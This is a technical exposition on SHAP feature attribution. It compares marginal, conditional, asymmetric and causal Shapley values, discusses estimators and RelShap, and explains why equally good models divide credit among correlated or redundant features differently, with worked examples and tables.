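When features are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP can divide the same prediction among them very differently. One example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which uses only one of its two features. Suppose both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction for the input (1, 1) is 1.

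SHAP needs the value of four teams, and three of them are the same in both versions. With no features known the expected prediction is 0, with $x_1$ known it is 1, and with both known it is 1. The versions differ when only $x_2$ is known. Marginal SHAP draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Conditional SHAP takes into account that $x_2 = 1$ makes a high $x_1$ likely. For these Gaussians, the expected value of $x_1$ is the correlation times $x_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.9$. Averaging over the two orders gives:

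$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\bigr] = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.45$$

For any correlation $\rho$, marginal SHAP gives the first feature $x_1$ and the second 0, while conditional SHAP gives them $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$. At (1, 1), the conditional values are $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$, so attribution shifts from the first feature to the second as $\rho$ increases.

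| Correlation | Conditional SHAP for $x_1$ | Conditional SHAP for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a correlation of 1, the features are duplicates and get equal attributions, even though the model uses only $x_1$. At −0.9, the unused feature $x_2$ gets a negative attribution because a high $x_2$ makes a low $x_1$ likely.

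A small change in the unused feature can also change the conditional attributions. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.1 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the prediction and the marginal attributions do not change, but the conditional attributions go from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.505, 0.495). This is consistent with the weaker stability guarantee for conditional SHAP.

Most users get the marginal version because the SHAP library uses it by default. Kernel SHAP fills in missing features this way (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026, *RelShap*). For tree models, the library offers a marginal method and a path-dependent one, and recent releases default to the marginal method, according to Gnasso (2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*). The path-dependent method needs no background sample and instead weights each branch of a tree by the share of training rows that went down it. Anyone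 who publishes SHAP values for a tree model should therefore state which method produced them.

### Unrealistic queries

In the opening example, when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2$ is usually near 0.9 and falls between 0.03 and 1.77 about 95% of the time. About 55% of the values that marginal SHAP fills in for $x_2$ are outside that range.

This does no harm for $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$ everywhere. But training constrains a model only where there are data. Suppose that training had instead produced

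$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - 2)$$

The extra term is zero unless $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 2, which happens for about four inputs in a million, so $g$ and $f$ would be indistinguishable on an ordinary test set. But when marginal SHAP fixes only $x_2 = 1$, 16% of the values it draws for $x_1$ are below −1, where the extra term is positive. This raises $v(\{2\})$ from 0 to 0.83, and the attributions change from (1, 0) to about (0.59, 0.41). Conditional SHAP gives (0.55, 0.45) for both models, because it almost never samples inputs where the extra term is positive.

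The marginal SHAP value of 0.41 is arithmetically correct, since $g$ does use $x_2$ for some inputs. But a reader will take it as a fact about the model's output for people like this one, when it comes almost entirely from inputs that nobody will ever submit.

Statisticians, including Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou in their 2021 paper "Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation", made the same complaint about older importance measures that shuffle one column of a dataset at a time. Gnasso cites that paper for the point that marginal sampling can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. Unrealistic queries also make marginal SHAP vulnerable to deliberate deception. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023), Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues warn that biased classifiers can fool SHAP.

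### Should an unused feature get credit?

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the conditional version. They want $v(S)$ to be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the closest in expected squared error. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should guess that the model will output 0.9. Marginal SHAP's value of 0 leaves out the information $x_2$ gives about $x_1$.

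Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, answer that a guess about the prediction is the wrong thing to compute. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. A person's income and debts may have common causes, but a user can type in a different income without altering the debts. Causal theory calls this an intervention and writes it as $do(X_S = x_S)$. The inputs that nobody has set keep their overall joint distribution, so

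$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument requires no knowledge of real-world causes, because its only causal claim is that a program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already the right quantity, and that replacing it with better conditional estimates makes SHAP worse.

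Their main example is the earlier case of two binary features that are always equal, where conditional SHAP gives the unused feature $x_2$ an attribution of 1/4 at (1, 1) for the model $f = x_1$. Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom for the value function $v$, not for the model, so this result doesn't violate the axiom, although it appears to. Under the conditional rule, learning $x_2$ changes $v$, so $x_2$ is not a dummy player in the game even though the model ignores it.

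Sundararajan and Najmi had already objected to giving credit to features that a model never uses. They propose SHAP with a fixed baseline, which they call Baseline Shapley, and support it with a uniqueness theorem. In the opening example, it gives attributions of (1, 0) with baseline (0, 0). However, it can still query the model on unrealistic inputs.

They also object that averaging over a distribution breaks symmetry. In their example, the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and the features are independent. Each feature is either 1 or 2, and the probability of a 2 is $p$ for the first and $q$ for the second. At (2, 2) the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ when $p \neq q$ even though the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because if 2 is common for one feature and rare for the other, the rare value has done more to move the prediction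 away from its average. Their reply is persuasive as long as the reader knows that attributions are measured relative to that average.

The intervention argument is weaker for unrealistic queries. A program returns an output for any numbers, so evaluating $g(-1.5, 1)$ makes sense if the aim is to describe the program. It is much less clear why that output should affect an explanation given to a loan applicant. It also doesn't always matter which of two near-duplicate features a model uses, since retraining may change which one it uses.

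Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and colleagues gave the dispute its usual labels in their 2020 paper "True to the Model or True to the Data?". Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, agrees that the two versions have different targets and that neither is the only defensible choice. Marginal SHAP measures how setting inputs affects the prediction, while conditional SHAP shows which features carry information about it.

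A loan applicant who wants a different decision needs marginal SHAP values, because conditional SHAP would credit $x_2$ with 0.45 even though changing $x_2$ could not change the prediction. Conditional SHAP is more useful to a hospital deciding which measurements to keep collecting, because $x_2$ can largely replace $x_1$ if that measurement is missing. An auditor may need both. If ethnicity is an input that a lender's model does not use, its marginal attribution is zero even when the model relies on a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity. A nonzero conditional attribution would indicate this correlation, but would not establish that the model uses ethnicity itself.

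*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic set-up does not match the proposed uses of the results, and advises against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The opening example supports some of that caution. Both 0 and 0.45 are correct answers to well-defined questions, but a chart labelled "SHAP value" does not show which question was answered.

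### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional SHAP requires estimating how the missing features are distributed given every subset of known features. Aas and colleagues proposed four ways to do this.

The simplest treats all features as jointly Gaussian. The software estimates their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ from the training data, and the expected values of the missing features are then

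$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

In the opening example, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ gives $x_1$ a conditional mean of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. A separate formula gives its spread. An error in the estimated correlation also changes the attributions, so an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.9 would change the split from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.6, 0.4).

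For features that are far from Gaussian, the second method uses each feature's ranks to convert it to a Gaussian scale, applies the formula there, and converts the results back. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula.

The third method takes the missing values from real training rows instead of using a formula for the distribution. It gives more weight to rows whose known features are close to the input's. If $D$ is the scaled distance between a row and the input, measured on the known features only, the weight is $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. With a small $\sigma$, the results are noisy because they depend on a few close rows. With a very large $\sigma$, all rows get equal weight, which turns the method back into marginal SHAP. The method also works poorly when many features are known, because few rows are close to the input on all of them. The fourth method therefore uses weighted rows for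 teams of up to three known features and one of the Gaussian methods for larger teams.

Aas and colleagues tested these estimators on simulated data, for which they could compute the conditional Shapley values accurately. The table gives the average absolute error for a boosted-tree model with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features.

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
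| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Weighted rows | 0.307 |
| Weighted rows, then copula | 0.236 |
| Weighted rows, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

Tree SHAP was designed to account for some of the dependence between features, but here it did no better than Kernel SHAP. In a simpler test with a linear model and three Gaussian features, marginal SHAP was further from the conditional values than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

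Another option is to train a separate model on each team of features and use its prediction as $v(S)$. If the target in the opening example were $x_1$ itself, a good model trained on $x_2$ alone would predict 0.9 at $x_2 = 1$, the same value as conditional SHAP. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, point out that training can take too long and show that refitting can give wrong values if the full model handles some features flexibly and others linearly. In their simulation, refitting failed to carry over a curved effect from one feature to a correlated one.

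El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, look for a method that needs less computation. Corr-SHAP assumes Gaussian features and, by default, replaces the missing ones with their conditional means instead of drawing many possible values. It also samples fewer subsets made up of highly correlated features, then reweights the sample to correct for this.

Filling in the mean is exact for a linear model such as $f = x_1$, but not in general. For $f = x_1^2$ with $x_2 = 1$ known, the conditional mean of $x_1$ is 0.9, so Corr-SHAP's default would use $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The correct average adds the conditional variance of $x_1$, 0.19, to give 1. Reweighting the teams cannot remove this error. El Hamdi and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, which are not linear, and did not compare the results with true conditional values. They report a median ratio of 1.00 between Corr-SHAP's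 attributions and Kernel SHAP's on all four datasets. This shows that the two have a similar scale, but not that either is accurate.

In one of their datasets, which closely resembles the opening example, the outcome depends only on the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are near-copies of it, with correlations of about 0.99 along the chain. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four features, while the other methods gave most of it to $x_1$ or $x_2$. El Hamdi and colleagues describe that concentration as a collapse and the even spread as coherent with how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues would presumably favor giving the credit to $x_1$, at least where the trained model relies only on $x_1$, because the other three features then don't affect the prediction.

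They also pool attributions over all cases and features, and interpret the other methods' heavier tails as a sign of instability. But attributions should differ between cases, so a wide spread is not evidence of instability.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Most estimators don't report a margin of error. Gnasso provides one for a related quantity, the importance of a feature over a whole dataset. The calculation still uses Shapley's formula, but the value of a set of features is now the negative of the average squared difference between the full prediction and the conditional expectation given those features. A feature scores highly if knowing it makes the model's predictions easier to guess.

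For $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.9, this importance is 0.595 for $x_1$ and 0.405 for $x_2$. Gnasso's own test uses $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and the unused $x_2$. The exact conditional importance of $x_2$ is 1.28, and its marginal importance is 0. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows, $x_2$ was significant every time with the conditional method and 5% of the time with the marginal method, as expected for a test with a 5% error rate. More data will not bring the two versions together, because their estimates converge to different values.

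The conditional intervals become unreliable when correlation is high, which is when users would most want them. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of datasets. In a second simulation, where the model used both correlated features, the share of intervals containing the true value changed as follows:

| Correlation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
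| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

With only 60 datasets per row, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the fall at 0.9 is far larger and persisted with more data. Gnasso explains that the estimates still approach the true values, but the formula for their standard error understates how much they vary when two features are nearly interchangeable.

Assuming the wrong kind of dependence also causes errors. In another simulation, two features were more closely related at low values than at high ones, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent. The intervals for those features contained the true value in 80% and 88% of datasets.

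### How far the two versions diverge on real data

Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP on smartphone sensor data from people doing everyday activities. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a random record with both methods. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and marginal SHAP came closer to it.

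That outcome was guaranteed, apart from sampling error, because marginal SHAP reduces to exactly this formula for a linear model. The simulations by Aas and colleagues have the opposite bias because they treat conditional Shapley values as the truth. Neither set of experiments can establish which version is right, but both show a large gap between the two versions.

Aas and colleagues also trained boosted trees on 12,696 customers to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of their bank transactions. They compared marginal Kernel SHAP with their best conditional estimator. The two methods gave very similar SHAP values for two features that were almost independent of the rest, including the relative variability of savings balances, but very different values for the highest current-account balance, which was strongly related to many other features.

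Summing the attributions within groups of related features did not make the conditional and marginal versions agree. For one customer, the same group contributed most toward predicting default in the conditional version and most against it in the marginal version. Aas and colleagues consider the conditional explanation more trustworthy because that estimator did better in their simulations, but this assumes that conditional values are the right target. A bank that had to tell this customer what counted against the application could not determine from the attributions alone which version to use.

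### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Marginal and conditional SHAP both ignore the direction of cause and effect between real-world features. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2020 to take that direction into account. Their method keeps the conditional value function but averages only over feature orderings that add causes before their effects.

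If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the opening example, the only permitted order is $x_1$ then $x_2$. Adding $x_1$ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1 and adding $x_2$ doesn't change it, so the attributions are (1, 0). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ comes first and its attribution is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for $x_1$.

In the same year, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which keep all the orders but change the value function, so that $v(S)$ is the expected prediction after an intervention on the real features in $S$. Janzing and colleagues also intervene, but only on the numbers entered into the model. In the causal version, intervening on one feature also changes the features it affects. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the expected $x_1$ to 0.9. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$.

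The table shows all four versions applied to $f = x_1$ at (1, 1), assuming the stated relation accounts for the whole correlation of 0.9.

| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| A third factor causes both | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 |

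Van de Wiel and colleagues argue for using asymmetric Shapley values in cancer research. Genes may affect how far a tumour has advanced, which in turn affects survival. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes the tumour's stage often improves predictions very little, so researchers may conclude that the genes are irrelevant. If the calculation always adds genes before stage, it also credits them with the part of their effect that acts through stage.

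With genes (G), disease stage (D) and a third feature such as age (C), the asymmetric method permits only the three of six orders that place genes before disease stage: GDC, GCD and CGD. Disease stage joins after genes alone in one of these orders and after both genes and age in the other two. In a simulation with four features, the genes were half as important as disease stage under the ordinary conditional method and twice as important under the asymmetric one.

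The asymmetric method has this effect only with the conditional value function. With the marginal value function, both orders give (1, 0) in the opening example, so ruling out one order changes nothing. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore hold that anyone who accounts for direction should also account for correlation.

Asymmetric attributions require the correct causal order. A biologist can be fairly confident that inherited genes come before a tumour, but income and debts may influence each other. Reversing one arrow in the example changes the asymmetric attributions from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9).

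### RelShap and impossible combinations

Some unrealistic combinations are impossible, not just rare. Lee and colleagues give the example of a loan model whose inputs include an applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older). Age determines life stage, but when marginal SHAP explains the rejection of a 35-year-old, it fills in life stages from other applicants and runs the model on a 35-year-old in the "older" group.

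Their method, RelShap, collects such rules from the structure of the database, the query that built the training table and the data, then restricts SHAP to combinations that obey them. For the rejected applicant, ordinary Kernel SHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap reduced that attribution to 0, and age became the most important feature. The researchers evaluated every team of features and every background row, so sampling noise did not cause the change. They caution that the attribution may not be exactly zero in other cases.

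A controlled test used a model that outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an extra amount whenever age and life stage contradict each other. No real applicant has such a contradiction. The table shows how many of the feature coalitions each method evaluated contained one.

| Method | Teams with an impossible combination |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
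| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

ManifoldShap queries only points within an estimate of the data manifold. As the researchers increased the extra amount, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age more often. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap were less sensitive to this increase but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap always ranked age first.

The test favors RelShap because a penalty for contradictions cannot affect a method that never forms them. It also tests estimators more than definitions. The true conditional distribution gives impossible combinations zero probability, so the 4.8% is estimation error. That error is still informative because it occurred with only two features and one simple rule.

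On nine larger datasets, the standard methods broke at least one rule in roughly two thirds or more of the teams they evaluated. Applying the rules changed the three top-ranked features by an average Jaccard distance of 0.38 to 0.57, depending on which rules were used. Replacing one feature out of three gives a distance of 0.5, so typically about one of the three features changed. It is not known whether people find the new explanations more useful, and Lee and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

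RelShap doesn't help with combinations that are improbable but possible. In the opening example, a correlation of 0.9 makes no combination impossible, so RelShap has no rule to apply. It falls back on the marginal distribution, and the model $g$ would still get (0.59, 0.41). An automatic search of the data could also produce a false rule. In a sample of continuous measurements, nearly every value of $x_1$ occurs only once, so $x_1$ appears to determine $x_2$ exactly. Lee and colleagues have users inspect the rules before applying them, and warn that false rules found in small datasets would affect the explanations.

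## Why equally good models divide credit differently among redundant features

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, and the quantity to predict equals that measurement. Every model of the form

$$f_a(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

then predicts perfectly, whatever the value of $a$. No training or test row can tell these models apart, but their attributions differ. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG and SHAP both give $(a, 1-a)$, because in a linear model each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Marginal SHAP gives the same numbers if the features average 0.

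| $a$ | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −9 |

With $a = 10$, both methods credit $x_1$ with raising the prediction by 10 and $x_2$ with lowering it by 9. These calculations are correct, since the model would output 10 for the input (1, 0), but the value of $a$ that training produced was arbitrary. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem here because it gives each feature 1/2 for every $a$.

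### What the data leave open

In this example, the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. When both features rise by 1, the output of $f_a$ rises by $a + (1-a) = 1$, which the training data determine. When $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, the output changes by $2a - 1$, and the value of $a$ is unconstrained because no training row has $x_1 \neq x_2$. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, which moves the input partly along the data manifold and partly off it. The partial derivatives therefore depend on $a$, and the IG attributions are arbitrary even though every point on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a realistic input.

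The path can also leave the manifold. Suppose $x_2 = x_1^2$ in every row, and take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1^2)$$

The extra term is zero on all the data for any value of $c$. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is off the curve, and the model outputs $0.5 + 0.25c$ there. IG and SHAP with the same baseline both give $(1-c, c)$. SHAP's result depends on the model's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are also off the curve.

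In both examples, the attributions sum to 1 for every model. By completeness, the sum equals the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and models that fit the data agree on these outputs if both points are realistic. With an unrealistic baseline, such as a black image, the sum can also differ between models.

Weighted sums are not the only models that fit duplicates. The model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fits them just as well. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, prove that if a model depends on several copies of a feature only through their maximum, IG with a zero baseline gives all the copies the same attribution. (The maximum has no gradient at a tie, so this needs a convention that shares the slope evenly. Software that assigns the whole slope to one copy would give that copy everything.)

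Axiotis and colleagues worry that copies of one feature can crowd out the rest. By completeness, $t$ copies each get $1/t$ of the credit the single feature would have had. If that credit was 6 and the next feature has 1.5, three copies get 2 each and fill the top three places. Five copies would get 1.2 each, so all of them would rank below the next feature even though their joint credit is four times as large. Axiotis and colleagues count equal shares as a failure because they want a short list of features that preserves the prediction. They accept that someone who wants an attribution for every feature should want equal shares for redundant ones.

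Axiotis and colleagues also apply IG to a model's fit to data instead of to one prediction, and find that it can give misleading attributions even in linear regression. In the model with $a = 10$, let switches $w_1$ and $w_2$ scale each feature from absent (0) to present (1), and score the model by minus its mean squared error. If the measurement has mean 0 and variance 1, the score is $-(1 - 10w_1 + 9w_2)^2$. IG credits $x_1$ with 10 and $x_2$ with −9. Yet switching on $x_1$ alone lowers the score from −1 to −81, so the feature with the large positive attribution makes the fit much worse on its own. They prove that the gap between a feature's IG attribution and the change in score from switching on that feature alone is at most half the largest sum of a switch's mixed second derivatives. That limit is 90 here, which equals the gap between −80 and 10.

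### Near-duplicates in least squares

Real features are seldom exact copies. Take two standardized features with correlation $r$, and let the target be $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It helps to rewrite the features as their average $s = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and half their difference, $d = (x_1 - x_2)/2$:

$$\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 = (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,s + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,d$$

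The new variables are uncorrelated, with variances $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$. Least squares therefore estimates their coefficients separately. With $n$ rows, the variance of each estimate is $\sigma^2/n$ divided by the variance of the variable it multiplies:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1 + \hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1+r}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1-r}$$

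At $r = 0.99$ the two factors are about 1 and 200. The data determine the joint credit well but its division poorly, because only the small differences between $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry information about how to divide it.

The table is based on datasets of 1,000 rows, with noise of variance 1 and true coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions equal the estimated coefficients. The last column gives the probability that the weaker feature ranks first in a new dataset.

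| Correlation | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 1.41 | 44% |

In the last row, an error of ordinary size turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 1.3 and −0.3.

This barely affects predictions. At $r = 0.99$, swapping the coefficients to 0.4 and 0.6 adds 0.0008 to a mean squared error of about 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes this as a ridge in the loss, along which credit can move between the features while the loss barely changes. It also points out that when the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased estimator of the difference can have a lower variance.

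More data would help determine how to divide credit between two near-duplicate features. Estimating the difference between their coefficients as precisely as the sum takes $(1+r)/(1-r)$ times as many rows, where $r$ is the correlation between the features, or 199 times as many at $r = 0.99$. That much data is often unavailable, and for exact duplicates no number of rows is enough.

### How different models settle the division

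Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For exact duplicates with coefficients $a$ and $1-a$, this sum is $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1/2$, so ridge gives them equal credit on every run. But equal credit is not evidence that both features matter. If the target depends on $x_1$ alone, with coefficient 1, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$, then ridge with plentiful data and a penalty weight of 0.1 returns coefficients of about 0.52 for $x_1$ and 0.43 for $x_2$.

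The lasso penalizes absolute values instead. This rules out $a = 10$, where the penalty is 19, but the penalty is exactly 1 for every $a$ from 0 to 1, so which of these values you get depends on the software. A program that starts with all coefficients at zero and updates one at a time puts all the weight on whichever column it updates first.

In small samples, the lasso often keeps just one of two very similar features. But if two imperfect copies have equal effects and data are plentiful, the lasso's objective has a single minimum where their coefficients are equal, so it keeps both or drops both. *The Attribution Impossibility* therefore overstates the case when it says that the lasso always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group, which would make the ratio of the kept feature's attribution to a dropped feature's infinite at any positive correlation.

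Random forests train each tree separately. If each of 100 trees picked one of two interchangeable features at random, each feature would get about 50 picks, give or take 5, and the relative imbalance would shrink as the forest grew. The paper gives an informal argument of this kind and no experiment. The argument holds only if the trees pick independently, but they all learn from resamples of one dataset. If $x_1$ happens to predict slightly better in that dataset, many trees may pick it.

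In a network trained by gradient descent, the starting weights affect how redundant features share credit. In the simplest case, a linear model with two identical inputs, both weights receive the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. If the inputs instead have a correlation of 0.99, training does correct the difference, but at 1/199 of the speed at which it corrects the sum, so a run that stops early keeps much of its random starting difference.

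Larger networks have no such formula, so the evidence is experimental. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports results for 20 networks trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumours by 30 measurements, many of them closely related. It counts a pair of features as unstable if their order in the global SHAP ranking reversed more than 10% of the time. For the networks, 87% of the 435 pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for boosted trees. To check for sampling noise, the paper also explains a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in that test, so most of the instability came from retraining. Redundancy does not account for all of it, because the 435 pairs include weakly related features and features that hardly matter to the model.

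### Boosted trees and the feature chosen first

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that because each tree in boosting corrects the errors of earlier trees, whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to use gains a lasting advantage. In their account, the first tree removes part of the shared signal, and what remains slightly favours the feature already used, so credit accumulates on that feature over thousands of trees.

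One experiment used a group of five features with correlations of 0.9 and equal true importance. In a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew steadily with the number of trees. The share stayed flat when the same total number of trees was split among independently trained models and their attributions were averaged. The ranking was also least reproducible for the biggest model. On a stability score where 1 is best, a tuned single model scored 0.958 and a single model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. On the breast cancer data, the usual single model scored only 0.376.

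The experiments support the claim that more sequential trees can make the division less even, but the explanation is less certain. In the simplest linear form of boosting, a small step on $x_1$ reduces the remaining errors' correlation with $x_1$ more than their correlation with $x_2$, so the next step goes to $x_2$ and the steps alternate between the features. Another possible reason, based on the least-squares calculation, is that a short boosting run fits mainly the joint signal, much as ridge does, while a longer one starts to fit the noisy difference between the features.

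*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three researchers, turns the first-mover account into a formula. It assumes that after the first tree the chosen feature goes on competing with its full signal, while the other competes only with the fraction $1 - r^2$ that the first does not explain. With $T$ trees, the two features then get

$$\frac{T}{2-r^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2}$$

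splits. At $r = 0.9$ and $T = 100$ these are 84 and 16. If attributions are proportional to split counts, their ratio is $1/(1-r^2)$, or 5.3.

The measured ratios of split counts were much smaller. The researchers trained 100-tree models on 2,000 rows with ten features in two groups of five, and repeated this with 30 random seeds.

| Tree depth | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
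| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 (a single split) | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

They therefore correct the ratio to $1/(1 - \alpha r^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A single split at the middle of a Gaussian feature captures $2/\pi$ of its variance, or 64%, and the best fit for single-split trees is $\alpha = 0.60$. With that fitted value, the ratio at $r = 0.9$ is 1.95, close to the measured 1.99.

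The correction works less well for deeper trees. At depths 6 and 10, split counts are already uneven at a correlation of 0.3 and become only slightly more uneven at higher correlations, so most of the imbalance must have another cause. Split counts are also an imprecise guide to attributions, since SHAP credit per split varied by about 35% between features for single-split trees and 66% for deep ones. The paper describes its ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions.

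### Neural networks on sea temperature maps

Removing redundant features is an option for a table of loan applicants but hardly for a map, where neighbouring cells are always correlated. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, distinguish two ways correlation could make an explanation unreliable. The attribution method might describe the network badly, or the networks themselves might have learned different functions.

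They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations from real observations. The target was a sum of 460 functions, one per cell, so the correct attribution for each cell was the value of its function. They strengthened the correlations step by step to get nine versions of the data, and drew 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million samples from each. For each of the 36 combinations, they trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights, for a total of 360.

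They explained 100 validation maps per combination with SHAP and with gradient times input. They left out IG because an earlier study on this kind of data had found almost no difference between IG and gradient times input. SHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations per map before its values stopped changing from run to run.

Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the correct attributions, but it widened the spread of agreement scores, so some explanations were excellent and others poor. The spread jumped sharply at the sixth of the nine correlation levels. With 1,000 samples, the average even rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps are easier to learn from. With a million samples, the networks matched the correct attributions closely at every level of correlation. The least-squares formula has the same pattern, because more rows can make up for a small $1-r$.

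Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions, partly because tests of whether the attributions matched each network's behaviour gave similar scores at all levels of correlation. Summing SHAP values over blocks of 2 × 2 cells also brought them much closer to the correct totals, so the networks seem to have disagreed mostly about which of several neighbouring cells to use. The conclusion is well supported for these data, but with 1,000 samples the networks also predicted less accurately, so some of the spread there must come from poor fits. The target had no interactions between cells, and the networks were not convolutional, unlike many that researchers use on real maps.

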